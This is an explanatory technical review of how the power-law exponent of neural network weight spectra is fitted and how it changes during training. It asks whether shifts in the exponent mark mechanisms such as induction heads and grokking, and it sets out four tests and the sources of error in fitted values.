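# Power-law exponents of neural network weight spectra during training

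## What is a heavy-tailed weight spectrum, and what would it take for its exponent to reveal a mechanism?

Most of the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network are entries in its layers' weight matrices. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W. This multiplication takes each of a set of perpendicular input directions, stretches it by some factor, and maps it to a matching output direction. The stretching factors are the singular values of W. Their squares are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which make up the layer's weight spectrum. A large eigenvalue corresponds to a direction that the layer amplifies strongly.

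Before training, the entries of W are random and the spectrum has a compact shape that theory predicts. After training, most layers of a large network have a heavy-tailed spectrum. Some eigenvalues are far larger than the rest, but their sizes trail off so gradually that no clear cutoff separates them from the ordinary ones. A power law often fits this tail, and its exponent, α, usually falls as training continues. Computing α requires the saved weights but no data. A change in α might mark when a particular mechanism forms inside the network, or it might only reflect that training has progressed.

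### The random baseline

Take a matrix with N rows and M columns, N at least as large as M, and fill it with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero and variance σ². Write Q for the ratio N/M. As the matrix grows at fixed Q, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N settle into the Marchenko–Pastur law, with density

ρ(λ) = (Q / 2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

between two edges, λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)², and zero outside them. (Dividing by N rescales the eigenvalues and leaves α alone.) With unit variance, a square matrix has eigenvalues between 0 and 4, and a matrix four times as tall as it is wide has them between 0.25 and 2.25. The edges are sharp even at realistic sizes. The largest eigenvalue strays from λ₊ by an amount of order M^(−2/3), roughly a hundredth for a thousand columns. An eigenvalue well past the edge is therefore good evidence that training has put some structure into the matrix.

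Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, compared this law with two image classifiers. In LeNet5, a small network from 1998 that they retrained, the law matched one layer of 2,450 by 500 weights well. The bulk of the layer's 500 eigenvalues ended near 3.5, a few extended as far as 5, and a handful of isolated spikes reached about 25, so noise and signal were easy to separate. In AlexNet, from 2012, the law did not acceptably fit a layer of 4,096 by 1,000 weights. The eigenvalue density fell off without a visible edge, and a power law described it better.

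### What the exponent measures

Under a power law, the density of eigenvalues λ above some tail cutoff λ_min is proportional to λ^(−α). Plotted on logarithmic axes, this density is a straight line with slope −α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. The open-source tool WeightWatcher fits α to each layer by maximum likelihood.

It helps to turn the density into a statement about ranked eigenvalues. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, write the density with its normalizing constant: p(λ) = ((α − 1)/λ_min) · (λ/λ_min)^(−α). Integrating from λ upwards gives the fraction of tail eigenvalues larger than λ, which is (λ/λ_min)^(−(α−1)). If the tail holds n eigenvalues, the k-th largest sits about where that fraction equals k/n. Solving for λ gives

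λ_k ≈ λ_min · (n/k)^(1/(α−1)),

so the k-th largest eigenvalue falls as k^(−1/(α−1)). For a tail of 100 eigenvalues that follows this rule exactly, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

| α | λ_k falls as | 10th largest, relative to the largest | 100th largest, relative to the largest | Share of the tail's total held by the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/k | 0.10 | 0.01 | 56% |
| 4 | k^(−1/3) | 0.46 | 0.22 | 20% |
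| 6 | k^(−1/5) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 15% |

If all the eigenvalues in the tail were equal, the top ten would have a 10% share, so a spectrum with α = 6 is already close to having no heavy tail. The step from 4 to 2 changes the spectrum far more than the step from 6 to 4. At α = 2, the eigenvalues between 1 and 10 add as much to the total as those between 10 and 100, because the larger ones are fewer but proportionally bigger. Below 2, the few largest dominate the sum. Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, bases part of his argument that α = 2 is ideal on this balance between small and large eigenvalues.

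### The claim of heavy-tailed self-regularization

Heavy-tailed self-regularization (HTSR) is the theory that made α popular. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, model a trained weight matrix as random noise plus a signal. They argue that training builds correlations into the weights at every scale, that these correlations produce a heavy tail in the spectrum, and that a heavier tail (up to a point) goes with better performance on unseen data. The network regularizes itself in the sense that training limits overfitting even without an added penalty. In one experiment, they changed only the batch size, the number of examples per update, in a small version of AlexNet. As they reduced it from 500 to 2, the spectra of the fully connected layers changed continuously from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose.

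Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, give the usual interpretation of the exponent α. A layer with α above about 6 is close to random, or only weakly heavy-tailed. Between 2 and 6 it has the heavy tail of a well-trained layer, and 80 to 90 percent of layers in large, well-trained networks fall in this range. Below 2 the tail is very heavy, which they take as a sign of overfitting and rarely see in the best open models. The lower boundary is fairly stable across the literature, but the upper one varies. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, place it loosely at 5 to 6 because it can depend on the shape of the matrix. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) puts under-trained layers above 4, which would include a layer with α = 5 that *SETOL* counts as well-trained.

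None of these thresholds comes from a theorem. Martin himself calls HTSR phenomenological, meaning that it organizes observations without deriving them from first principles. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026), Wilson, Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues wrote that spectral metrics of this kind lacked a rigorous statistical justification, and set out to supply one for a network's final layer. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), replacing a standard normalization step with a bounding function raised the share of layers with α below 6 from 63.6% to 92.2% in the largest model trained on the larger dataset, but validation loss was 27.9% worse.

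### Two mechanisms with known histories

Here, a mechanism is a set of components that has acquired an identifiable function. To test whether α changes when a mechanism forms, researchers need a case where they already know which mechanism forms and roughly when, and two cases suit this best.

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that continues repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text (tokens are words or pieces of words) and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this behavior to two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, copies into each position a record of the token before it. The later one, the induction head itself, uses those records to find positions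 whose predecessor matches the current token. A single-layer transformer cannot chain two heads this way, so it has no induction heads. In larger models, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In that window, the training loss had a small bump and the models got much better at using earlier context to predict later tokens.

Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is perfect. According to *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), it was first described in 2022, in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. In a small digit classifier that Prakash and Martin trained, training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, but test accuracy peaked only at about a million. Work from 2023 showed that a one-layer transformer does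 modular addition using a Fourier transform and a trigonometric identity. It divided the transformer's training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The circuit may form at a different time from the jump in test accuracy, so anyone who claims that α marks grokking has to say which event they mean.

### Marker or clock

One interpretation is that a shift in α indicates a mechanism. Prakash and Martin lean toward this interpretation, reporting that large drops in α toward 2 coincide with the onset of grokking. Liu, Wang and Li (2025) take a similar view of a different mechanism in *Distributed Specialization*. They found that the weights of the roughly 1% of final-layer neurons with the most influence on predictions of rare tokens had a lower α than those of random groups of the same size.

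On the other reading, α tracks the overall progress of training. He and colleagues used it this way, without reference to any particular mechanism. They fitted a power law to one attention matrix of an English–Chinese translation model over 205 passes through the data, divided training into three stages by the behaviour of the fit, and derived a rule for when to stop. The batch-size experiment also fits this reading better, since changing one general training setting shifted the whole spectrum. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes the transition from the Marchenko–Pastur law to a heavy tail as smooth. If α drifts smoothly downward during training, it will correlate with anything that grows over the same period, including induction heads.

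The two readings can both be true. If hundreds of mechanisms form in overlapping windows and each shifts the tail slightly, their combined effect is a smooth decline. The dispute is then about whether any single mechanism's effect can be distinguished from the others.

α alone also cannot identify a mechanism, because it depends only on the singular values of W. In the decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, Σ holds the singular values, and U and V hold the output and input directions. Replacing U and V with random rotations destroys whatever the matrix did for the network but leaves every singular value, and therefore α, unchanged. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) uses this construction as a null model for attention heads and looks for departures from it. α cannot be used to detect such departures because it is the same in the null model by definition. At best, researchers can use α to date or locate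 a mechanism that other evidence has already identified.

### Four tests

Four tests can distinguish a marker of a mechanism from a clock, which only tracks training progress. They also apply to the local learning coefficient, a measure of how degenerate the loss landscape is around a model. Li ran close variants of all four on another property of the weights, how much an attention head's query–key matrix (which sets where the head attends) works by rotation, so the tests are practical.

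To pass the timing test, α has to depart from its smooth trend when the mechanism forms. Spectral measures often change too early or too late. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracked the effective rank of a network's embedding matrix, roughly the number of directions that matter in it, and found that it kept shrinking for 10,000 steps or more after the jump in test accuracy. A Fourier-based measure that Truong cites from other work moved about 1,700 steps before the jump. Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide the order of events. In two models from the public Pythia family, Li saw the previous-token head's behaviour and its rotational signature both appear between steps 512 and 1,000, but there was no checkpoint in between to show whether either came first.

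The location test requires the shift to occur only in the matrices that carry the mechanism. For induction heads, that means comparing the layers that hold the two heads with the other layers. If α dips everywhere at once, a change in the learning rate explains the dip as well as a new circuit does. The random groups in Liu and colleagues' study are the right kind of control, though groups this small leave few eigenvalues to fit. Even a spectral signature in the right place may not correspond to what the network depends on. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Li removed the direction-sensitive part of each head's query–key matrix, one head at a time. Removing it from a known induction head damaged induction the most, but no spectral score predicted which heads would matter.

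In the prevention test, researchers stop the mechanism from forming and check whether the shift disappears. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) offers a model for this test, using a gap in the spectrum of the training updates instead of the exponent. The gap shrank in all 12 runs that grokked, by a factor of 40 on average, and in none of 12 runs on the same tasks without weight decay, the penalty that pulls weights toward zero. Weight decay acts on the weights directly whether or not the network groks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grokking. Six runs that kept weight decay but used tasks the network never grokked are better controls, and the gap shrank in one of them.

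Induction heads allow a neater test. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Olsson and colleagues built a "smeared key" variant, which supplies the previous-token step inside the attention computation and so lets the circuit form in a single layer. One-layer models can form induction heads only with this change, so if α marks the mechanism, only the modified model should show the shift. A missing signature would not prove that the mechanism is absent, however. When Li used a penalty to eliminate the rotational signature in toy models, the circuit still formed, about 1.4 times later.

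To pass the last test, the added-information test, α must predict the mechanism better than step count and loss do by themselves. Both are available without extra analysis and already track most of what happens in training. Wilson and colleagues found that a quantity computed from the final layer's spectrum follows test error closely during training. This is evidence about model quality, but it can't show that α adds information, because test error and step count move together. α should also be compared with simpler spectral measures. On GPT-2, Li's rotational score added nothing reliable to a plain measure of how asymmetric the matrix is, though it did add something on Pythia and Llama models. For α, the most direct comparison would be between two runs at the same step and the same loss, only one of which has the mechanism. If their exponents match, α only tracks how far training has progressed.

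## How is the exponent fitted, and how far can a fitted value be trusted?

Fitting α takes a short calculation on one saved matrix. The least reliable step is choosing the tail cutoff λ_min, because the formula for α gives a number for any set of eigenvalues, even one that doesn't follow a power law.

### From a weight matrix to α

He and colleagues fitted the attention matrices of their translation models with the standard procedure, which has four steps.

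1. Compute the singular values of W and square them to get the eigenvalues of WᵀW.
2. Take each eigenvalue in turn as a candidate for λ_min, and keep the n eigenvalues at or above it.
3. For each candidate, compute the maximum-likelihood exponent, the α that makes the observed tail most probable: α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min).
4. Find the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the real tail and that of the fitted law. Keep the candidate with the smallest distance, along with its α̂.

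The formula in step 3 comes from maximizing the log-likelihood of the tail, which is n ln(α − 1) − α Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min) up to a constant. Its derivative is zero when n/(α − 1) = Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min), so α̂ − 1 is the reciprocal of the average logarithmic distance from the cutoff to the tail eigenvalues. The log-likelihood has curvature of magnitude n/(α − 1)² at its peak, which gives a standard error of about (α̂ − 1)/√n.

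Suppose λ_min = 1 and the tail holds five eigenvalues: 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10. Their logarithms are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, which sum to 4.97. The estimate α̂ is then 1 + 5/4.97, or about 2.0, with a standard error of 1.0/√5, or about 0.45. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.17, because the fitted law puts 17% of the tail between 1 and 1.2, where there are no eigenvalues. The standard error is only a rough guide with five values. The exact 95% interval for α runs from about 1.3 to 3.1. It overlaps both the range that HTSR associates with overfitting and the lower part of its well-trained range.

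The error shrinks slowly as the tail grows, and it is larger for lighter tails:

| Eigenvalues in the tail | Standard error at α = 2 | Standard error at α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Short tails also bias the estimate upwards. With n eigenvalues in the tail, α̂ − 1 is on average n/(n − 1) times its true value, which is 25% too large for five eigenvalues and 1% too large for a hundred.

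These formulas hold for independent draws from a power law with a cutoff fixed in advance. He and colleagues explicitly assume independence in their proofs, but eigenvalues of the same matrix aren't independent. Even in a random matrix they repel each other, so they are more evenly spaced than independent draws. The formula also leaves out the uncertainty in the cutoff, which can easily add more error than the formula covers. Its result is best read as a rough scale for the error.

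### Exponents for eigenvalues and for singular values

Some papers fit the singular values instead of their squares, the eigenvalues λ, which changes the exponent. If s = √λ, then dλ = 2s ds, so λ^(−α) dλ is proportional to s^(−2α) · s ds, and the density of singular values falls as s^(−(2α − 1)). An α of 2 for eigenvalues becomes an exponent of 3 for singular values, and an α of 4 becomes 7. The conversion is also exact for the maximum-likelihood estimate, because taking square roots halves every logarithm in the sum, and it doubles the standard error.

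A third convention reports α − 1, the power with which the fraction of eigenvalues above λ falls as λ grows. One proposition in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* uses the letter α for this quantity. A published exponent of 3 could therefore mean an α of 3, 2 or 4, depending on the convention.

### The Hill estimator and the fixed tail fraction

Many papers that adjust training layer by layer avoid the cutoff search. They use the Hill estimator, which applies the same formula to the k largest eigenvalues and takes the next one down as the cutoff:

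PL_Alpha_Hill = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_(n−i+1)/λ_(n−k)), summed over i = 1 to k,

where n is now the number of eigenvalues in the whole spectrum, sorted in increasing order. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*, set k = n/2, so that the upper half of the spectrum always counts as the tail. They note the trade-off in k: a small k makes the estimate noisy, and a large k biases it by drawing in eigenvalues that don't belong to the tail. A fixed fraction doesn't rescue very small layers. The last layer of their small classifiers has ten outputs and therefore at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, which leaves five for the estimate, as in the example above.

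Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, prefer the Hill estimator because it has worked more reliably in tuning networks. It also suits a curve of the exponent across checkpoints, because every fit uses the same number of eigenvalues.

A Hill estimate on half the spectrum usually covers much more than the tail. For the Marchenko–Pastur law of a square matrix, the Hill formula with k = n/2 gives an α of about 2.1, so an untrained square layer would score close to the value considered ideal under HTSR. He et al. searched for the cutoff instead and got 9.92 for one matrix after the first pass through the data, when it had not yet developed a heavy tail. The thresholds of 2 and 6 apply to fits with a searched cutoff, not to a Hill estimate on half the spectrum.

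### Does a power law fit better than the alternatives?

Researchers compare a power law with another candidate distribution by fitting both to the same tail and subtracting the alternative's log-likelihood from the power law's. A positive difference, R, favours the power law, and a p-value indicates whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. He et al. required R > 0 and p < 0.1 to call a matrix heavy-tailed.

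The paper focuses on the value matrix in the first encoder layer, where the power law fit significantly better than an exponential distribution in all three models. It reports that this advantage lasted throughout training. Its summary lists only two other matrices per model, all query or key matrices, although the smallest three-layer model has 27 attention matrices. Beating an exponential is also weak evidence for a power law, because an exponential has a light tail by definition.

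He and colleagues "frequently observed" that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the eigenvalue follows a bell curve, fit better than a power law on the English–Chinese task. Their examples include the same value matrix at the first epoch, but they left out the detailed results, so we don't know how often this happened. They kept the power law based on earlier work and because no test can reliably separate the two distributions unless the dataset is exceptionally large. That is a fair reason to use α as a summary, but it also means that the fits don't establish a power law.

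They did not test a truncated power law, λ^(−α)e^(−bλ), which follows a power law at small λ and falls off exponentially at large λ. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* reports that this form can describe weight spectra more informatively than a pure power law. Because the pure power law is the special case b = 0, a likelihood comparison can never favour it over the truncated form. A more useful test is whether b differs from zero by more than noise.

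He and colleagues also built an absolute test. They drew 10,000 synthetic samples from true power laws for each of several exponents and tail sizes, and found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance never exceeded 2/√n for a tail of n values. They then counted a spectrum as heavy-tailed if its distance was below that threshold. This rule almost never rejects a true power law, but it also accepts many other distributions. For example, if a tail's excess over the cutoff is exponential with a mean equal to the cutoff, the fitted α is 2.7, and the largest gap between the tail's cumulative distribution and the fitted power law's is only about 0.10. A typical sample of 100 eigenvalues from this light tail would pass, because the threshold is 0.20 at that size and doesn't fall to 0.10 until the tail holds 400.

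The choice of distribution matters for the exponent's curve over training because only a pure power law has the same slope everywhere on logarithmic axes. The slope of a log-normal whose logarithm has variance v steepens by 0.69/v each time λ doubles. If the true tail is log-normal with v = 1, doubling the cutoff raises the local exponent by about 0.7, even though the spectrum hasn't changed.

### False movement between checkpoints

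When two candidate cutoffs fit almost equally well, a tiny change in the weights can switch which one the search selects, making α jump. In He and colleagues' models, most α values for the first value matrix lay between 2 and 4 when the search selected the cutoff, and between 1.8 and 2.6 when they fixed it at 0.1. In their largest model, α rose from 2.44 at epoch 50 to 3.13 at epoch 200 while the cutoff moved to larger eigenvalues, so the change in cutoff may explain at least part of the rise.

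Fixing the cutoff at an absolute value causes a different error. If every weight in the layer grows by the same factor, the shape of the spectrum stays the same, but more eigenvalues pass the threshold and α can change. A cutoff at a fixed fraction of the spectrum, or at a fixed multiple of the median eigenvalue, avoids this error.

A fitted exponent is less reliable when the tail contains few eigenvalues, as it does for a single attention head. In GPT-2 each head is 64 dimensions wide, so its query matrix has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. If half of them make up the tail and α is 3, the standard error is 0.35. The upward bias also grows as the tail gets shorter. If the true α is 3 and the search keeps 30 eigenvalues at one checkpoint and 8 at the next, the average estimate rises from 3.07 to 3.29 even though the underlying law has not changed.

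The fitted α depends on a matrix's shape, even without training. The Marchenko–Pastur distribution narrows as a matrix becomes more elongated, and a narrower spectrum gives a larger α. The same Hill estimate that gives 2.1 for an untrained square matrix gives about 3.8 for an untrained 512-by-100 matrix, the size of the last layer in one of Hu and colleagues' image classifiers. It gives about 5.2 for an untrained 768-by-64 matrix, the size of one head's query matrix in the smallest GPT-2.

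Hu and colleagues call this aspect-ratio bias. Their remedy, FARMS, slides a window of fixed proportions over each weight matrix to cut out overlapping submatrices, then applies the Hill formula to their pooled eigenvalues. Because every layer uses the same window proportions, every layer has the same random baseline. For a convolutional layer, whose weights form a four-dimensional array, they treat each kernel position as a separate matrix, pool the eigenvalues across positions, and average the resulting exponents over the blocks of the matrix.

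The most direct check used two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and VGG-19, with freshly initialized weights. The ordinary method gave some layers much higher exponents than others, though no layer had learned anything, and the last layer's exponent rose with the network's width. FARMS gave nearly the same exponent for every layer at every width.

The numerical gains come from pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller. The baseline method removes more weights from layers with a larger α. At 80% removal from the language model LLaMA-7B, with one common pruning technique, the corrected exponents cut perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 96.02 to 79.42, or 17.3%. But at 85% removal from the newer LLaMA-3.1-8B, with another technique, perplexity rose from 3,499 to 3,766. Because nobody knows a layer's true exponent, better pruning is indirect evidence for a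 better α, and the test on untrained networks is stronger evidence.

A layer keeps its shape throughout training, so aspect-ratio bias can't create a dip in that layer's curve. The bias does distort the location test, which compares layers that may differ in shape, and any average over layers. FARMS can also make a mechanism harder to find, because it can make a faint learned direction hard to distinguish from noise. If the direction is spread evenly over a large square matrix, halving the side of the window halves the direction's singular value but shrinks the random background only by a factor of √2. Window size affected the results of the pruning experiments. The best result used windows of 2,000 by 2,000, while windows of 500 by 500 gave perplexities between 88 and 99, some no better than the uncorrected method.

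A shift in the mean of the weights can add an outlier to the spectrum. Suppose the entries of W are independent noise with standard deviation σ, and their mean drifts from zero to μ. The shift adds a matrix whose entries all equal μ, which has a single nonzero singular value, |μ|√(NM). For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, an outlier separates from the bulk once |μ| passes about 0.03σ. At a mean of 0.1σ, the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW/N is about 12σ², while the bulk still ends at 4σ². One outlier hardly changes an average over 500 logarithms, but it can dominate a short tail or move the cutoff chosen by search.

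Subtracting the mean entry before the fit removes this outlier. Another check is to shuffle the entries of W, which destroys learned correlations between rows and columns but preserves the mean. An outlier that remains after shuffling doesn't come from those correlations. Prakash and Martin call such outliers "correlation traps".

### Fitting the whole spectrum with HTMP

Fitting the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur (HTMP) family requires no cutoff because the family describes every eigenvalue, from the bulk to the tail. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* introduced it as a model for trained networks.

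The HTMP family weakens the repulsion between eigenvalues. In an ordinary random matrix with N eigenvalues, the joint probability density contains a factor |λ_i − λ_j| for every pair, so two eigenvalues almost never coincide. HTMP changes each factor to |λ_i − λ_j|^(κ/N). An ordinary matrix has κ = N, so κ goes to infinity as the matrix grows, and the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. If κ stays finite, the repulsion is weak and the spectrum spreads out. At κ = 0 the eigenvalues are independent. The "high temperature" in the name comes from a physical analogy in which eigenvalues are charged particles and weak repulsion corresponds to a high temperature.

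In this account, κ measures how little structure a matrix has, and a diagonal matrix has κ = 0. For a matrix made of n × n blocks, each of size m × m, κ is mn if there is no further structure. If the eigenvectors have to factor into a part for the blocks and a part within them, κ drops to about n/m + m/n. For n = 1,000 and m = 10, κ falls from 10,000 to about 100.

The fitted version has a second parameter, β, which sets the scale. Write γ for M/N, the reciprocal of Q, where N and M are again the numbers of rows and columns. The density that Wilson and colleagues use is

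ρ(x) = β (βx)^(κ/2γ − 1 − κ/2) e^(−βx) / [Γ(κ/2 + 1) Γ(κ/2γ) |U(κ/2, 1 − κ/2γ + κ/2; −βx)|²],

where Γ is the gamma function and U is a standard special function, Tricomi's confluent hypergeometric function. For large x the density is proportional to x^(κ/2γ − 1 + κ/2) e^(−βx). Multiplying every eigenvalue by a constant divides β by that constant and leaves κ alone.

In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, a smaller κ means a heavier tail, while Wilson and colleagues describe a larger κ as heavier. The descriptions differ because each holds a different quantity fixed. The mean eigenvalue is κ/(2γβ), so raising κ at constant β moves the whole spectrum upwards and puts more weight at large values. If the mean is fixed instead, a smaller κ gives a more spread-out spectrum, because the variance divided by the squared mean is γ(1 + 2/κ), which follows from the moments that Wilson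 and colleagues derive. For a matrix four times as tall as it is wide, this ratio is 0.75 at κ = 1, 0.30 at κ = 10, and 0.25 under the Marchenko–Pastur law. The ratio κ/β, which Wilson and colleagues call scale-based heaviness, is 2γ times the mean eigenvalue, and a power-law α contains no information about that mean.

To fit the family, Wilson and colleagues take γ from the shape of the matrix and subtract the smallest eigenvalue, τ, from all the others. They often choose β to match the mean, which leaves only κ to search for. They pick the κ that minimizes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance over the whole spectrum.

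No formula converts κ and β into α, because the factor e^(−βx) makes the HTMP density steepen steadily on logarithmic axes. Far out in the tail, the local exponent is βx + 1 − (κ/2)(1 + 1/γ). If HTMP is the right description, α has no single true value, and the fitted value depends on where the fit begins.

For some matrices, Wilson and colleagues removed the five largest and five smallest eigenvalues because extreme values made the fit harder, and they note that the family doesn't cover a random bulk with separate spikes. The method can therefore miss a mechanism that adds a few strong directions to a layer, because its effect would appear first in the eigenvalues that the procedure discards or fits badly.

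### Error bars for a checkpoint curve

The eigenvalues of a saved matrix are known almost exactly, so with a fixed fitting rule, a change in α between two checkpoints reflects a real change in that matrix. However, the same change might not appear in another training run or under another reasonable fitting rule. An error bar on α can represent either of these uncertainties.

Training several runs with different random seeds, and saving them at the same steps, shows how much α varies between runs at each step. A dip in α that marks a mechanism should recur when the mechanism forms in each run. If it forms at slightly different steps, the curves need to be aligned on that event before averaging, or the dip will blur. With only one run, the standard error can be estimated as (α̂ − 1)/√n, where n is the number of tail eigenvalues. At α = 3 with 100 tail eigenvalues, the standard error is 0.2,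 so two independent fits would have to differ by almost 0.6 to be two standard errors apart. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their weights, so this overstates the jitter from one checkpoint to the next. The step-to-step scatter of α during a stretch of training in which nothing notable happens is a better guide to that jitter.

The plot should show the uncertainty from the fitting rule as a separate band. Each point on the curve should be reported with its cutoff λ_min and number of tail eigenvalues, so that readers can see whether a jump in α coincides with a jump in the cutoff. Refitting every checkpoint at a few fixed tail fractions, say the top 10%, 25% and 50%, shows which changes in α appear at every fraction. The value of α will differ between fractions, so the comparison should be of how it changes over training. Applying the same fit to a shuffled copy of each matrix gives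 a baseline with the same dimensions and entries. The gap between the two curves is the part of α that depends on how the weights are arranged.

A search over many layers also needs a stricter threshold than two standard errors. The smallest GPT-2 has 48 main weight matrices in its 12 layers, so a hundred checkpoints would give 4,800 fits, and more than 200 would fall outside a two-standard-error band by chance. Choosing the layers and the training window before looking at α avoids most of this problem. For a mechanism with a known history, such as an induction head, behavioural tests can identify both.

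## How does the exponent change as training proceeds?

In the networks that researchers have followed closely, α drops steeply near the start of training and changes much less afterwards. In transformers, α settles first in the feed-forward matrices, but the query and key matrices end up with the heaviest tails. α can rise again late in training. After very long training, the spectra of attention heads can stop looking like a power law, so no single exponent describes them.

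### The 5+1 phases

Martin and Mahoney gave the first general account of how a weight spectrum develops. They model the weight matrix as noise plus a signal Δ, the part that the layer has learned. As Δ grows, the spectrum moves away from the Marchenko–Pastur law. They track this with the soft rank, λ₊/λ_max, which is the upper edge of the random bulk divided by the largest eigenvalue.

| Phase | What the spectrum looks like | Soft rank |
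|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko–Pastur law fits all of it | About 1 |
| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues pile up just past the edge of the bulk | Slightly below 1 |
| Bulk plus spikes | A random bulk, with a few isolated eigenvalues well past the edge | Below 1 |
| Bulk decay | Many eigenvalues past the edge, which is no longer sharp | Small |
| Heavy-tailed | No identifiable edge; a heavy-tailed law fits better | About 0 |
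| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues at zero, with one or a few dominating the rest | Not used |

The first five phases are the normal progression. Rank collapse is the "+1", a failure that comes from regularizing too strongly.

A random-like spectrum doesn't mean that the layer has learned nothing. Suppose Δ is a single direction with singular value θ, added to noise of unit variance in an N-by-M matrix. An eigenvalue leaves the bulk only when θ exceeds (NM)^(1/4), and it then sits at

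λ_max = (1/Q + θ²/N)(1 + N/θ²),

where Q is N/M and the eigenvalues are those of WᵀW/N. For a layer of 4,096 by 384 weights, the threshold is about 35, while the largest singular value of the noise alone is about 84. A learned direction can therefore be more than a third as strong as the strongest noise direction and still leave no visible mark on the spectrum.

Martin and Mahoney's small version of AlexNet has a layer of exactly that size. They trained the network with a batch size of 16 and no explicit regularization. The layer's spectrum matched the Marchenko–Pastur law at the start, had a bulk with spikes within a few epochs (passes through the data), and changed little after that. Over the run, the largest eigenvalue rose from about 3 to about 4, so if the edge of the bulk stayed near 3, the soft rank fell only to about 0.75. The number of spikes is uncertain, because Martin and Mahoney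 removed 9 eigenvalues from the bulk under one placement of the edge and 18 under another. The stable rank fell as training and test accuracy rose, and levelled off when they did.

That run never reached the heavy-tailed phase. Martin and Mahoney saw the full progression across the separate runs of their batch-size experiment, and they induced rank collapse with an extreme penalty on the weights. Their picture of one run passing through all five normal phases is hypothetical, and they note that the phases can also be used to compare finished models. The phases are better read as a scale of how strongly structured a matrix is than as a sequence that training follows. α has a clear meaning only near the heavy-tailed end of that scale. In the earlier phases the spectrum doesn't follow a power law, so the fitted α depends on the edge of the bulk or on a few spikes.

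### A steep fall and a partial rebound

The exponent's fall is visible epoch by epoch in the three translation models of He and colleagues, which have between 9.6 and 19.2 million parameters and were small enough to save often. An important difference from large language models is that these models trained mostly on repeated text, because all 205 epochs used a corpus of only 12.7 million English tokens.

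He and colleagues divide the history of one matrix, the value matrix of the first encoder layer, into three stages. (In attention, the query and key matrices determine where each position looks, and the value matrix determines what information it collects there.)

- In the first stage, which ended between epochs 24 and 27 in all three models, α and the tail cutoff were high and erratic. The largest model had some values of α between 10 and 13.
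- In the second stage, α stayed below 3 and clustered around 2.5, while the cutoff settled near 0.1.
- In the third stage, the cutoff gradually rose and improvements in the loss became small.

He and colleagues analysed epochs 1 to 55 and then only short windows around epochs 100, 150 and 200, so the third stage could start anywhere in a gap of more than 40 epochs.

In the largest model, α was 9.92 after the first epoch, 2.44 at epoch 50 and 3.13 at epoch 200. If the fits hold, the tenth-largest eigenvalue was about 77% of the largest at epoch 1, 20% at epoch 50 and 34% at epoch 200. Since α was already below 3 by epoch 25, more than 90% of its fall took place in the first eighth of training. This percentage somewhat overstates how much the spectrum changed early on, because changes between high values of α barely affect it, but the rank exponent 1/(α − 1) also made at least two-thirds of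 its change in that period.

The moving cutoff doesn't fully explain the later rise in α. He and colleagues also saw fewer and smaller extreme eigenvalues at epoch 200 than at epoch 50, so the tail itself had contracted. The loss kept falling over those 150 epochs, from 2.10 to 2.02, so α rose without the model getting worse.

The clean three-stage curve is partly a result of selection, because He and colleagues chose this attention matrix for its strong heavy tail and smooth history. When they sampled the other attention matrices of the two smaller models every 50 epochs, α was more erratic in deeper layers than in the first. It was most erratic in cross-attention, the part of the decoder that looks back at the source sentence. For most of those matrices, the cutoff, which is the eigenvalue where the fitted tail begins, also rose during training. A dip in one of these noisier curves would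 be weak evidence that a mechanism had formed, because large movements are common in them.

### Which matrices have the heaviest tails?

He, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *One LR Doesn't Fit All*, recorded α for every type of matrix in a LLaMA-style language model with 135 million parameters as it trained on 3 billion tokens of web text. Every 100 steps, they computed the Hill estimate of α from the upper half of each matrix's eigenvalues. They wanted to give each layer its own learning rate, with higher rates for layers with lighter tails.

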